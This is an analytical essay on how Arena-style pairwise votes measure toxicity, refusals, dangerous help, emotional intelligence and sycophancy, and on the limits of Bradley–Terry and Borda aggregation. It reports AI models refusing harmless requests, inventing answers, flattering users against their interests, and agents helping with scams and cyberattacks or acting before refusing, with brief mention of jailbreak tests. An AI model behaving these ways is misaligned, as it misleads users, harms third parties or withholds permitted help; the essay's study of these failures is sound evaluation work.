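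Showing evidence before the vote might help ordinary users, but links alone won't, because voters favor answers with citations even when the citations are irrelevant. The site would have to display the sentence that supports or contradicts each claim. The 2026 study in which people had background material can't show whether this works, because it had no comparison group without the material. Arena could test it by showing the evidence to a random half of voters in battles where fact-checkers have found an error in only one answer. If voters normally catch one error in five and otherwise split evenly, 60% should choose the correct answer. If the evidence doubled the catch rate, 70% would, and about 350 votes in each group, excluding ties, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

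## What votes reveal about toxicity and refusals

Voters who miss a factual error would usually want to know about it, but voters who are shown harmful content may have asked for it. Someone who wants a scam email will prefer the model that writes a convincing one, and the people who would receive the email don't get to vote on it.

Toxicity, dangerous help and needless refusals are easy to confuse. Toxicity is abuse in the answer itself, such as insults, hatred or threats. Dangerous help is assistance with something that could hurt people, even if the answer is polite. A needless refusal turns down a harmless request. Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a model that refused every prompt would never insult anyone or help a criminal, but it would also refuse every harmless request.

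### Labelling conversations for toxicity

Researchers use classifiers to find toxic conversations because there are millions to check, too many to read. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million conversations with 25 models, collected on Arena and on a demonstration site for an open model called Vicuna. They ran every message through OpenAI's moderation API, a program that scores text for sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. They counted a conversation as unsafe if the API flagged any message in it, and 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%, met that definition.

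The share of flagged conversations doesn't measure how many answers were toxic, because the flagged message may be the user's. Sexual content, which is often not abusive, appeared in 62% of the flagged conversations, harassment in 39% and hate in 7%. None of the categories covers polite help with fraud or hacking.

Ordinary use probably produces fewer flags. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which reanalyzes the 777,453 English conversations in the same data, describes them as sessions in which people probe and compare models, often with adversarial or explicit prompts.

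The prompts users write also distort comparisons between models. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which Zheng and colleagues gave each model the same 50 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

| Model | Conversations with a flagged user message | Conversations with a flagged reply | Flagged replies to the same 50 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
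| Vicuna-33B | 22.8% | 21.6% | not tested |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.9% | 3.4% | 74% |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.2% | 2.7% | 66% (later version) |
| GPT-4 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.3% | 1.2% | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.8% | 0.2% | 16% |

The program flagged replies from the larger Vicuna about eight times as often as those from the smaller one, but it also flagged users' messages to the larger model seven times as often. Most of the difference seems to come from what people asked. Users could choose their model on part of the site, and those with explicit requests may have picked one they expected to answer. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) accounts for this in its model of Arena votes, where the chance of a refusal affects whether people send risky prompts at all. The test with 50 fixed prompts avoids the problem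 of users choosing their own models and prompts, but its margin of error is about ±13 percentage points.

The labels are also unreliable. Zheng and colleagues collected 110 messages that an older version of the moderation program had not flagged, most of them toxic, and labelled them by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the newer version scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. Because the test used only messages the older version had not flagged, it exaggerates how often the program fails on ordinary toxic messages. Llama 2 scored zero because it needlessly refused nearly all the labelling tasks.

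Older toxicity classifiers were trained mostly on social media posts. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested such classifiers on questions that people had sent to an open-source chatbot and found that these classifiers did poorly. Abuse on social media is often openly hostile, but a chatbot user might politely ask for a story that contains hateful text.

Even a good classifier is unreliable when toxic answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is toxic, and a classifier catches 80% of toxic answers but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 answers it would flag 80 toxic ones and 999 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. If a second model gave toxic answers a tenth as often, the classifier would flag 1.01% of its answers and 1.08% of the first model's, so the first model's rate would be only about 7% higher.

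### Why votes miss rare abuse

Votes are a much less precise way to detect the same difference. Suppose model A is toxic in one reply per 1,000 and model B in one per 10,000, and that every voter who sees a toxic reply votes against it. In all other battles the two are equally good. The formula used earlier for factual errors, with every error caught, gives

$$P(B\text{ beats }A)=\frac12+\frac{0.001-0.0001}{2}=0.50045$$

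This is a lead of about 0.3 rating points. For the 95% margin of error on the win share to be as small as the lead, the number of battles $N$ between the two must satisfy

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{N}}=0.00045,\qquad N\approx 4.7\text{ million}$$

It would take about 9.7 million battles to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.3-point difference between A and B, more than all the votes on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Based on LMSYS's 2024 estimate of the effect of length, A could also close that gap by writing answers less than a hundredth of a standard deviation longer than B's.

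Counting toxic replies directly would take only about 5,200 answers from each model to reach the same certainty as the 4.7 million battles. Among those answers, A would produce about five toxic replies and B one or none. Counting needs far fewer answers because it leaves out the random variation that harmless replies add to the vote total. Even with the imperfect classifier described above, about 157,000 answers from each model would be enough.

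Arena could collect such counts by adding a button to report abuse. Users are well placed to report insults they didn't ask for, which votes don't record. Not everyone would press the button, but the comparison between models would still be fair if users reported the same share of each model's abusive replies.

Some voters reward toxicity, such as users who ask a model to roast them and then vote for the harshest answer. The reasoning above depends on voters punishing it.

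### What a refusal costs

Refusals are much more common than abuse, and voters clearly dislike them. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied 49,938 battles from the same public dataset in which removing two votes changed the leader. Each battle had only one prompt, so voters judged the first answer rather than a later attempt to get around a refusal.

Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then sorted all the answers into five types with 88% accuracy. The types separate ethical refusals, based on safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, based on limits such as having no access to current prices. They also separate refusals from answers that include a reservation but still attempt the task.

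| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answered, with an ethical reservation | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answered, with a technical reservation | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The many ties among refusals probably come partly from battles in which both models refused. When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time.

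Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowers a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raises its chance of losing by 32, after adjusting for the two models, the length of the answers and their similarity to the prompt. If a tie counts as half a win, the expected score falls by about 35 percentage points. A model that refuses one more prompt in 100 would therefore lose about 2.4 rating points.

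A small increase in refusals can therefore cancel what a model gains in the ranking by being less toxic. In the earlier example, model B gained 0.3 points by being ten times less toxic than model A. It would lose that whole gain if its safety training also made it refuse 13 more prompts in every 10,000.

Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that Pasch's study makes no causal adjustment. This matters when comparing 8% with 36%, because the 8% comes from the unusual prompts that models refuse, while the 36% covers all kinds of prompts. It matters less for the 4%, which comes from battles where both models received the same prompt and only one refused.

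Kireyev measured how refusals affect whether users write again. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one another time. Kireyev compared such cases in public chat logs. In 7 of the 13 comparisons with enough data, refusals reduced the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. In one of these, users seemed more likely to write again after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the same request.

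Fewer users leave after a refusal than one might expect from the voting results. A voter on Arena can choose another answer on the same screen and lose nothing, whereas a person talking to one model has to rephrase the request or go elsewhere. The size of the voting penalty therefore does not reliably measure how much a refusal bothers people in ordinary use.

The wording of a refusal also matters. In Pasch's data, an ethical refusal one standard deviation longer than average was 9 percentage points more likely to win, and one that stayed closer to the user's topic did slightly better too. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a controlled user study, the way a model responded explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. People reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to partial help. A developer could recover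 some of the lost votes by training a model to refuse more gracefully, without changing which requests it refuses.

Voters' dislike of technical refusals also creates the risk that a model admitting it can't answer will lose to one that invents an answer. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Explaining the reason made infrequent refusals more acceptable, but refusals still ranked below invented answers.

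### Whether the refusals were justified

Voters may have been right to reject many of these refusals, because the prompts often seemed harmless. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation program, which left 70% of them unflagged. The unflagged prompts included requests for light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

This explains only part of the penalty. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while other refusals won 7% and lost 55%. Voters were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the prompt was flagged, but they still voted against them about four times as often as for them. Refusals to help with illegal acts did better, winning 15% of the time and losing 34%. The breakdown by category is less reliable, because the paper reports identical results for sexual and violent prompts even though it had 42 of one and 234 of the other.

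A missing flag also doesn't prove that a request was harmless, because the program overlooks some harmful prompts. A flag for violence, in turn, may only mean that someone is writing a crime novel. To determine whether the refusals were justified, people would have to read a random sample of the refused prompts and decide what a sensible model should have done.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, judge the voters more harshly. Unlike Pasch, they did not decide in advance what to look for. They converted both answers in each battle into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and took the difference. A program called a sparse autoencoder then learned to describe these differences with 32 recurring features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model put each feature into words, and they kept the descriptions that held up on new examples.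 They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and code.

In Arena's data, refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering the win rate by 31 percentage points. Leaving out sexual or intimate content lowered it by 14 points, and the effect remained when Movva and colleagues excluded every battle with an explicit refusal, so voters seem to reward some of this content for its own sake. When they read the battles where the refusal feature was strongest, they found that models correctly refused toxic requests while their opponents often complied, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

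Pasch looked at all ethical refusals, including many mild ones, whereas Movva and colleagues read the most extreme battles. Both studies' results can be true if most refusals were overcautious and voters also punished the justified ones. Pasch's data came from models of 2023 and early 2024, so newer models may make fewer needless refusals.

Other groups of people have the opposite preference. In HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices for training helpful and harmless assistants, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. Arena's votes against refusals therefore partly reflect who uses the site and what it asks them to judge. Visitors who bring their own requests and pick the better answer have little reason to consider how an answer might affect other people.

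These preferences affect models that learn from the votes. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena data and tested whether it could pick the safe answer on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where guessing scores 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After they reversed the votes in the 1,000 battles where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other skills.

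They also recalculated the ranking with reversed votes. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. That is a drastic correction, equivalent to turning about one in six of a model's battles from a defeat into a win. The recalculation also treats the refusal as the right answer in every reversed battle, though some of those refusals were probably needless. The new ranking shows how much depends on these votes, but it isn't more accurate.

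### Testing dangerous help directly

Arena's newest safety ranking, which appeared on December 3, 2026, relies on AI judges rather than votes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described it in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). From 180,000 real conversations, Arena chose 735 requests that a model should refuse, concerning cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models, working as agents in a sandbox without internet access, received each request five times, and other models judged whether the agents had helped.

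The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2%. Even if each request's five runs count as one observation, the gap between the two safest models is almost four standard errors. A few hundred well-chosen requests can therefore reveal differences in safety that millions of votes might miss.

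On average, models complied with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five runs. The test had no human follow-up, so this figure more likely shows how much a model's behavior varies from run to run. 凤凰网 instead presents it as agents giving in when someone keeps asking. M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3% of requests at least once. If it had had an independent 44.2% chance of complying with each request in every run, the figure would have been about 95%. The model must therefore have consistently refused some requests and helped with others most of the time.

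Agents helped with scams in 18.9% of runs and with cyberattacks in 11.6%. Those that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. Starting with a tool may just be a sign that the agent has already decided to help. In 29.5% of cases, an agent took some action before refusing, and a voter who read only the final message would not see that action.

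*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that model judges rate ethical refusals much more favorably than users do, but not technical refusals. This bias probably matters less when the judge only has to decide whether an agent helped with a dangerous task. It could still matter when the agent acted first and refused later, because the judge might give the refusal too much credit.

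The ranking is a preview and doesn't yet include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Its larger limitation is that it measures only dangerous help, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals withstand common attempts to bypass them. A single index can still hide whether a model errs by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones, so a buyer should look at the two error rates separately.

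Votes are more useful for detecting needless refusals than for the other two problems, because the person who made a harmless request can see that they didn't get what they wanted. But a vote against a needless refusal looks the same as a vote against a justified one, so someone has to sort the prompts first. Arena could have reviewers pick out clearly harmless prompts, then publish how often each model refused them and how often it lost as a result.

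Voters also penalize abuse they didn't ask for, but such abuse is too rare to affect the ratings noticeably. They often reward dangerous help, because the person who asked for it is also the judge. Asking voters about safety separately would not solve this, since most of HUMAINE's participants called a tie on that question, and a scammer who got the help they wanted is unlikely to mark the answer as unsafe.

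## What votes reveal about emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence is hard to judge from votes, even though the voters' own feelings are involved. An answer can give voters what they want while the harm comes later or falls on someone else. A person in a quarrel may vote for the answer that takes their side, just as a scammer votes for the answer that helps with the scam.

*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* explains that psychologists use "ability emotional intelligence" to mean skill at recognising, understanding and managing one's own and other people's emotions. For a chatbot, it means recognising a person's feelings and responding in a way that helps them. A full test would have to check whether the model read the person correctly and chose a helpful response, and whether the person was better off afterwards.

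Suppose a user has shouted at a colleague and asks two models what to do. One excuses the outburst, while the other is just as sympathetic but suggests an apology. The user votes before going back to work, so the vote can reflect only how the two answers felt. Most users also vote after a single exchange, so they don't see how a model would respond if their mood changed.

### Asking the person concerned

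Votes have one clear advantage in judging emotional intelligence, because only the voter knows what they felt and wanted. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle. Eleven Americans held 200 conversations with anonymous models on assigned topics such as money, friends and romantic relationships. At each turn they recorded changes in their mood, marked how the model had behaved and how they would have liked it to behave, and compared three replies: the model's original, one the model wrote after seeing their preferences, and one they wrote themselves.

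The researchers then tested how well 11 models from late 2024 to spring 2026 could predict the participants' answers. They also had each model write its own replies, which a model judge scored.

| Task | Leading model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the user's emotions (1 is perfect) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.278 | Mistral Large, 0.227 |
| Predict which behaviours the user wanted | Mistral Large, 82.7% | Claude Opus 4.7, 76.7% |
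| Pick the reply the user preferred | Claude Opus 4.7, 64.6% | Mistral Large, 51.7% |
| Write a good reply, according to a model judge (1 is perfect) | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.844 | Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.691 |

Opus 4.7 was the best at picking the preferred reply and the worst at predicting which behaviours users wanted. On average, five of the 11 models ranked the three replies slightly against the participants' preferences. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence consists of several largely independent skills, which a single score would hide. Some of this apparent independence may be noise, because ten of the 11 models scored almost the same on exact emotion labels.

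Outsiders also struggled to predict which replies the participants preferred. Three people read seven of the conversations and picked the preferred reply 50% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seven conversations is a very small sample, but the result supports the view that people are the best judges of whether they feel understood.

The model that predicts best isn't necessarily the best at comforting people. The participants never saw the replies that the 11 models wrote for the test, and the model judge's scores for those replies were only weakly related to the other results. The participants had also written one of the three replies themselves, so they may have favoured it. Because they gave all their answers in a single session, AttuneBench, like a vote, can't measure whether a conversation did any good.

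Two of its findings describe failures that an average of many short battles would hide. Models judged the original model's behaviour less accurately in the last third of a conversation (83.2%) than in the first (86.6%). They were also much worse at recognising the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis (0.202) than those of other participants (0.310). Only five participants had a diagnosis, so one or two unusual people could account for much of that gap. If the gap is real, a model could rank highly across all users and still do badly with the people who most need support.

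### Role-plays and simulated users

Other tests replace the person with a script or a second model, which makes them easier to repeat. EQ-Bench 3 has 45 role-plays, most with three pre-written user messages, according to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*. The scenes include parenting problems, conflicts between partners and tension at work. Before replying, the tested model has to explain what it and the other people in the scene think and feel.

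A model judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then compares two models' transcripts of the same scene on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, and whether the reply validated or challenged the person as the scene required. The program shortens long replies for these comparisons to reduce the advantage of length. A Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into ratings. The judge also scores warmth and compliance, which EQ-Bench displays but leaves out of the rating.

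Giving credit for an appropriate challenge improves on a simple vote, because a model can score well by disagreeing with the user. But the pre-written messages stay the same after a clumsy reply, and all the ratings depend on one judge, which EQ-Bench lists among its limitations. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, warned that single judges are prone to bias on subjective tasks such as this. Keeping the same judge makes old and new scores comparable, but that judge, Sonnet 3.7, dates from February 2025 and is far weaker than the models it now ranks.

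A high score may also reflect general ability. Lubrano and colleagues note that the first version of EQ-Bench correlated strongly with reasoning tests, so it wasn't clear that the test measured emotional intelligence separately. Published scores also don't give a clear picture of the field in late 2026. LLM Stats lists only two models, both versions of xAI's Grok 4.1, with scores of 1,586 and 1,585. That gap is much smaller than the margin of error in an example that EQ-Bench published, which was about 35 points for each rating.

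In *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent used a language model to simulate the user. They gave the simulated user a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as to vent or to get honest analysis. After each reply from the tested model, the language model estimates how the user's mood would change, updates an emotion score and writes the user's next message. The tested model's result is the average final emotion score over 100 conversations.

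To check the method, four people read 100 excerpts and decided whether the user's mood should rise or fall. The simulated user's reactions matched the majority's judgment 90% of the time. This is good evidence that it reacts plausibly from one turn to the next, although none of the four people was in distress.

The other main check is weaker. The emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess helping relationships, but DeepSeek-V3 both played the user and filled in the questionnaire, so the check mostly shows that one model is consistent with itself. A better precedent is *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which used simulated users to measure how human-like models seem, then compared the results with the impressions of 1,101 real people.

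### Agreement with Arena

In Zhang and colleagues' own table, the rank correlation between their scores and Arena's is about 0.77 across all 18 models. This contradicts their conclusion that social skill is unrelated to general helpfulness.

| Model | Emotion score (rank of 18) | Arena rating (rank among the same 18) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 79.9 (1st) | 1,408 (3rd) |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.2 (2nd) | 1,363 (8th) |
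| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 (4th) | 1,439 (1st) |
| Claude 3.7 with reasoning | 61.3 (8th) | 1,301 (14th) |
| o1 | 29.0 (17th) | 1,350 (12th) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 (18th) | 1,257 (17th) |

The two lists agree fairly strongly overall, but some models rank very differently on them, and votes would be a poor way to choose between those models for emotional support. The models range from older, weaker ones to the best of spring 2025, so general ability would produce some agreement on almost any test. Arena's voters may also reward real understanding, or the voters and the simulated user may both simply favor pleasing answers.

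We can't tell from the correlation which of these explanations is right. The last one is hard to dismiss because the top-ranked model was a version of GPT-4o, and a month later OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. Zhang and colleagues tested a different version, and its high score may be deserved. But if a simulated user's mood improves whenever a model agrees with it, the emotion score will rise whether or not the agreement is justified.

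### Warmth and accuracy

A pleasant manner would be harmless if it left the content of an answer unchanged. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it does, using five models from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then trained the models on the rewritten replies. They asked both the original and the warmer models questions with known answers.

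Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest when the user expressed sadness.

| Questions | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All, with no personal context | 7.4 |
| All, user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
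| All, user states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| All, user looks up to the model | 5.2 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and harder conditions, since the average on plain questions was lower.

The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. Apart from a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

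The training method was simple, and large developers may have better ones. When the team instructed models to be warm instead of training them, the effect was smaller and less consistent. The results therefore don't prove that a warm model has to be inaccurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

Votes would do little to discourage the errors. If voters catch one factual error in five, which seems plausible for Arena, 11.9 extra errors per 100 answers would reduce a model's win rate by only 1.2 percentage points. A cheerful tone could offset that loss, and sad users are probably less likely than most to check the facts.

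### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. It is the main obstacle to judging a model's emotional intelligence from votes, because voters can mistake agreement for understanding.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models still endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

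The researchers then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The model endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done. On 7-point scales, those it endorsed rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

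Across this and two similar experiments with imagined conflicts, participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points. Based on the spread implied by the confidence interval for that difference, a randomly chosen rating from the approval group would be higher than one from the disapproval group about 59% of the time. If votes followed the same pattern, sycophancy would add about 64 rating points on questions like these. If such questions made up one prompt in twenty, it would add about 3 points to a model's overall rating. These estimates are rough because each participant saw only one kind of answer and never compared the two.

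In one experiment, the researchers independently varied whether an answer took the person's side and whether it sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Taking the person's side raised the quality ratings, but the warm style had no clear effect on them. Arena could therefore still reward sycophancy even if it removed the effect of tone from its ratings.

The evidence of harm has limits. Nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference could come from people disliking disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found neutral answers hard to include because participants often took them as approval. The study measured intentions right after one conversation, and people may have reconsidered later.

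Even so, it shows why the person concerned can't be the only judge. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". They knew they felt supported, but couldn't tell that the model would have supported them whatever they had done.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made this mistake with ChatGPT, a product used by millions. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

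The update made several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made this worse. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

The testing before the release is more relevant to Arena. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In such trials, the company's measures usually include thumbs ratings, how much people use the model and which of two side-by-side answers they prefer. Arena collects the last of these. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' approval over the experts' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

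In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it would not help if a user stays happy with a model that keeps telling them they are right.

### What a better test would need

A better test would start with real problems that people bring themselves. AttuneBench assigned the topics, so most of its conversations did not start this way. Side-by-side battles also make it impossible to measure each model's later effects, because the user has read both answers and either could have influenced them. A site would have to give each person one model at random, as Agent Arena does with its agents, and let the conversation finish. It would also need to exclude people in crisis and direct them to human help.

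After the conversation, the site could ask users separately whether they felt understood and whether the answer gave them something useful to do or think about. Users are the right judges of whether they felt understood. Outside raters are a poor substitute and may be easily impressed. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), whom Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that third-party evaluators perceived AI as more compassionate than expert humans.

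The second question needs a follow-up some days later, when the person knows more. The site could ask what they did, how it turned out and whether they would still want the same advice. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, willingness to repair the relationship differed by 0.49 points between the two models. The site would need about 240 replies per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, or about 720 conversations per model if a third of users answered the follow-up. Real models probably differ less than those two did, and a difference half as large would require four times as many conversations. People may also be more likely to answer if things went well, so the site would have to report how many users did not answer for each model.

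Even a follow-up can't establish whether what the model told the person was true. Fact-checkers can review claims about medicine or law, but few quarrels have a verifiable answer. A tester can instead present the same quarrel to a model in two separate conversations, once from each side. If the model tells both people they were entirely in the right, it has contradicted itself, and the tester can see this without knowing who was at fault.

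## What is lost when judgements are combined into one score

Even if every voter were honest and careful, a ranking would still have to combine the votes of people who want different things. Suppose 51% of an arena's voters rank three models A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model fits these votes badly.

| Battle | Actual result | Result the ratings predict |
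|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 51% | A wins 33% |
| A against C | A wins 51% | A wins 69% |
| B against C | B wins 100% | B wins 82% |

A beats both rivals, yet B comes first, 123 points ahead of A. B's lead comes from its battles with C, all of which it wins. Because the formula gives each model only one strength, those wins also raise B's rating relative to A's. If the arena removes C, only the votes between A and B remain, and A leads by 7 points. The gap has moved by 130 points, although the votes between A and B are the same.

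More battles between A and B would help A, but A and B would have to meet about 25 times as often as either met C before A drew level. Arena's correction for unequal sampling is meant to cancel that kind of imbalance.

Either winner is defensible. B may be the safer recommendation for a stranger, because nobody ranks it last, while 49% rank A last. But A is the right answer for someone who wants to know which of the two most people prefer, and a single list can't give both answers.

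### The Borda count and hidden differences between voters

The Borda count gives the same result. Under this election rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. With 100 voters, A gets 102 points, B gets 149 and C gets 49. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry always produces the Borda order when all pairs meet equally often.

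This follows from the match between each model's predicted and actual wins. If $W_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s win shares against all the others, then

$$W_i+\frac12=\sum_{j}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

The sum includes model $i$ itself, which contributes the extra half. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $\theta_i$ for every model, so a model with more wins has a higher strength.

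Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data, such as who the voter is or what standard they applied. In the example, the hidden context is which of the two groups a voter belongs to. They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' votes. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

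Suppose mentioning the grants makes an answer one unit less useful to 80% of students and ten units more useful to the other 20%. The average student gains 1.2 units, but the answer that mentions the grants loses 80% of its battles, because a vote records which answer someone prefers and not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. They also point out that ignoring how strongly people feel has an advantage, because catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

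The Borda count can also give honest voters a reason to misstate their preferences. If the 51% who like A best voted for C over B, against their real preference, A would win with 102 points, to 100 for C and 98 for B. Min and colleagues simulated rigged votes between other models, which work in the same way.

### Arrow's theorem

A better formula can't remove every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order those two. No one person's ranking may always decide the result. The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why C could change the order of A and B. Majority votes between pairs meet all three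 conditions, but they can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no consistent ranking. The theorem doesn't show that such problems are common or that all rules are equally bad. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) measures how far five voting rules depart from the conditions.

### Cycles in Arena's votes

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested Arena's votes for cyclic patterns, which no set of single scores can reproduce. It found more of them than chance would explain, but the excess was small. On coding prompts, these patterns accounted for 8.1% of the variation in head-to-head results, against 4.5% expected by chance. On creative prompts the figures were 4.1% and 2.9%, and on mathematics prompts there was no excess.

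The evidence is also fragile. An excess as large as the one on coding prompts would occur by chance about one time in 11. When the analysis counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the overall excess was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Cycles in pooled votes can also arise from combining different voters and prompts, even if each voter is consistent.

In practice, cycles seem to matter little. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested statistical models that allow for cycles on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that they predicted new votes almost no better than models that don't.

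### Near-copies of models

Arena lists many near-copies, such as dated versions of the same model. Adding a near-copy can change the order of two other models, even when no matchup is very lopsided. Suppose model A beats B in 51% of battles, C in 54% and D in 62%, while B beats C in 62% and D in 54%. A's average win rate is 55.7% and B's is 55.0%, so A ranks higher. If an identical copy of C joins the list, A's average falls to 55.3% and B's rises to 56.8%, so B ranks higher. If the Bradley–Terry model described voters perfectly, adding the copy would not change the expected order.

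Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard Bradley–Terry fit used to train reward models has this weakness. Their remedy gives less weight to options that resemble others. In the example, counting C and its copy as half a model each would put A back in front. A site that did this would have to decide how similar two models must be before they share one model's weight, and a developer could argue that its new version deserves full weight.

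Bakshi and colleagues found that the ratings also misjudge battles between near-copies. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decided battles, but the two models' results against the same other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%. These win rates correspond to leads of 105 and 73 rating points.

| Pair of models | Decisiveness, ties left out | Decisiveness, ties as half wins | Share of ties |
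|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 44% |
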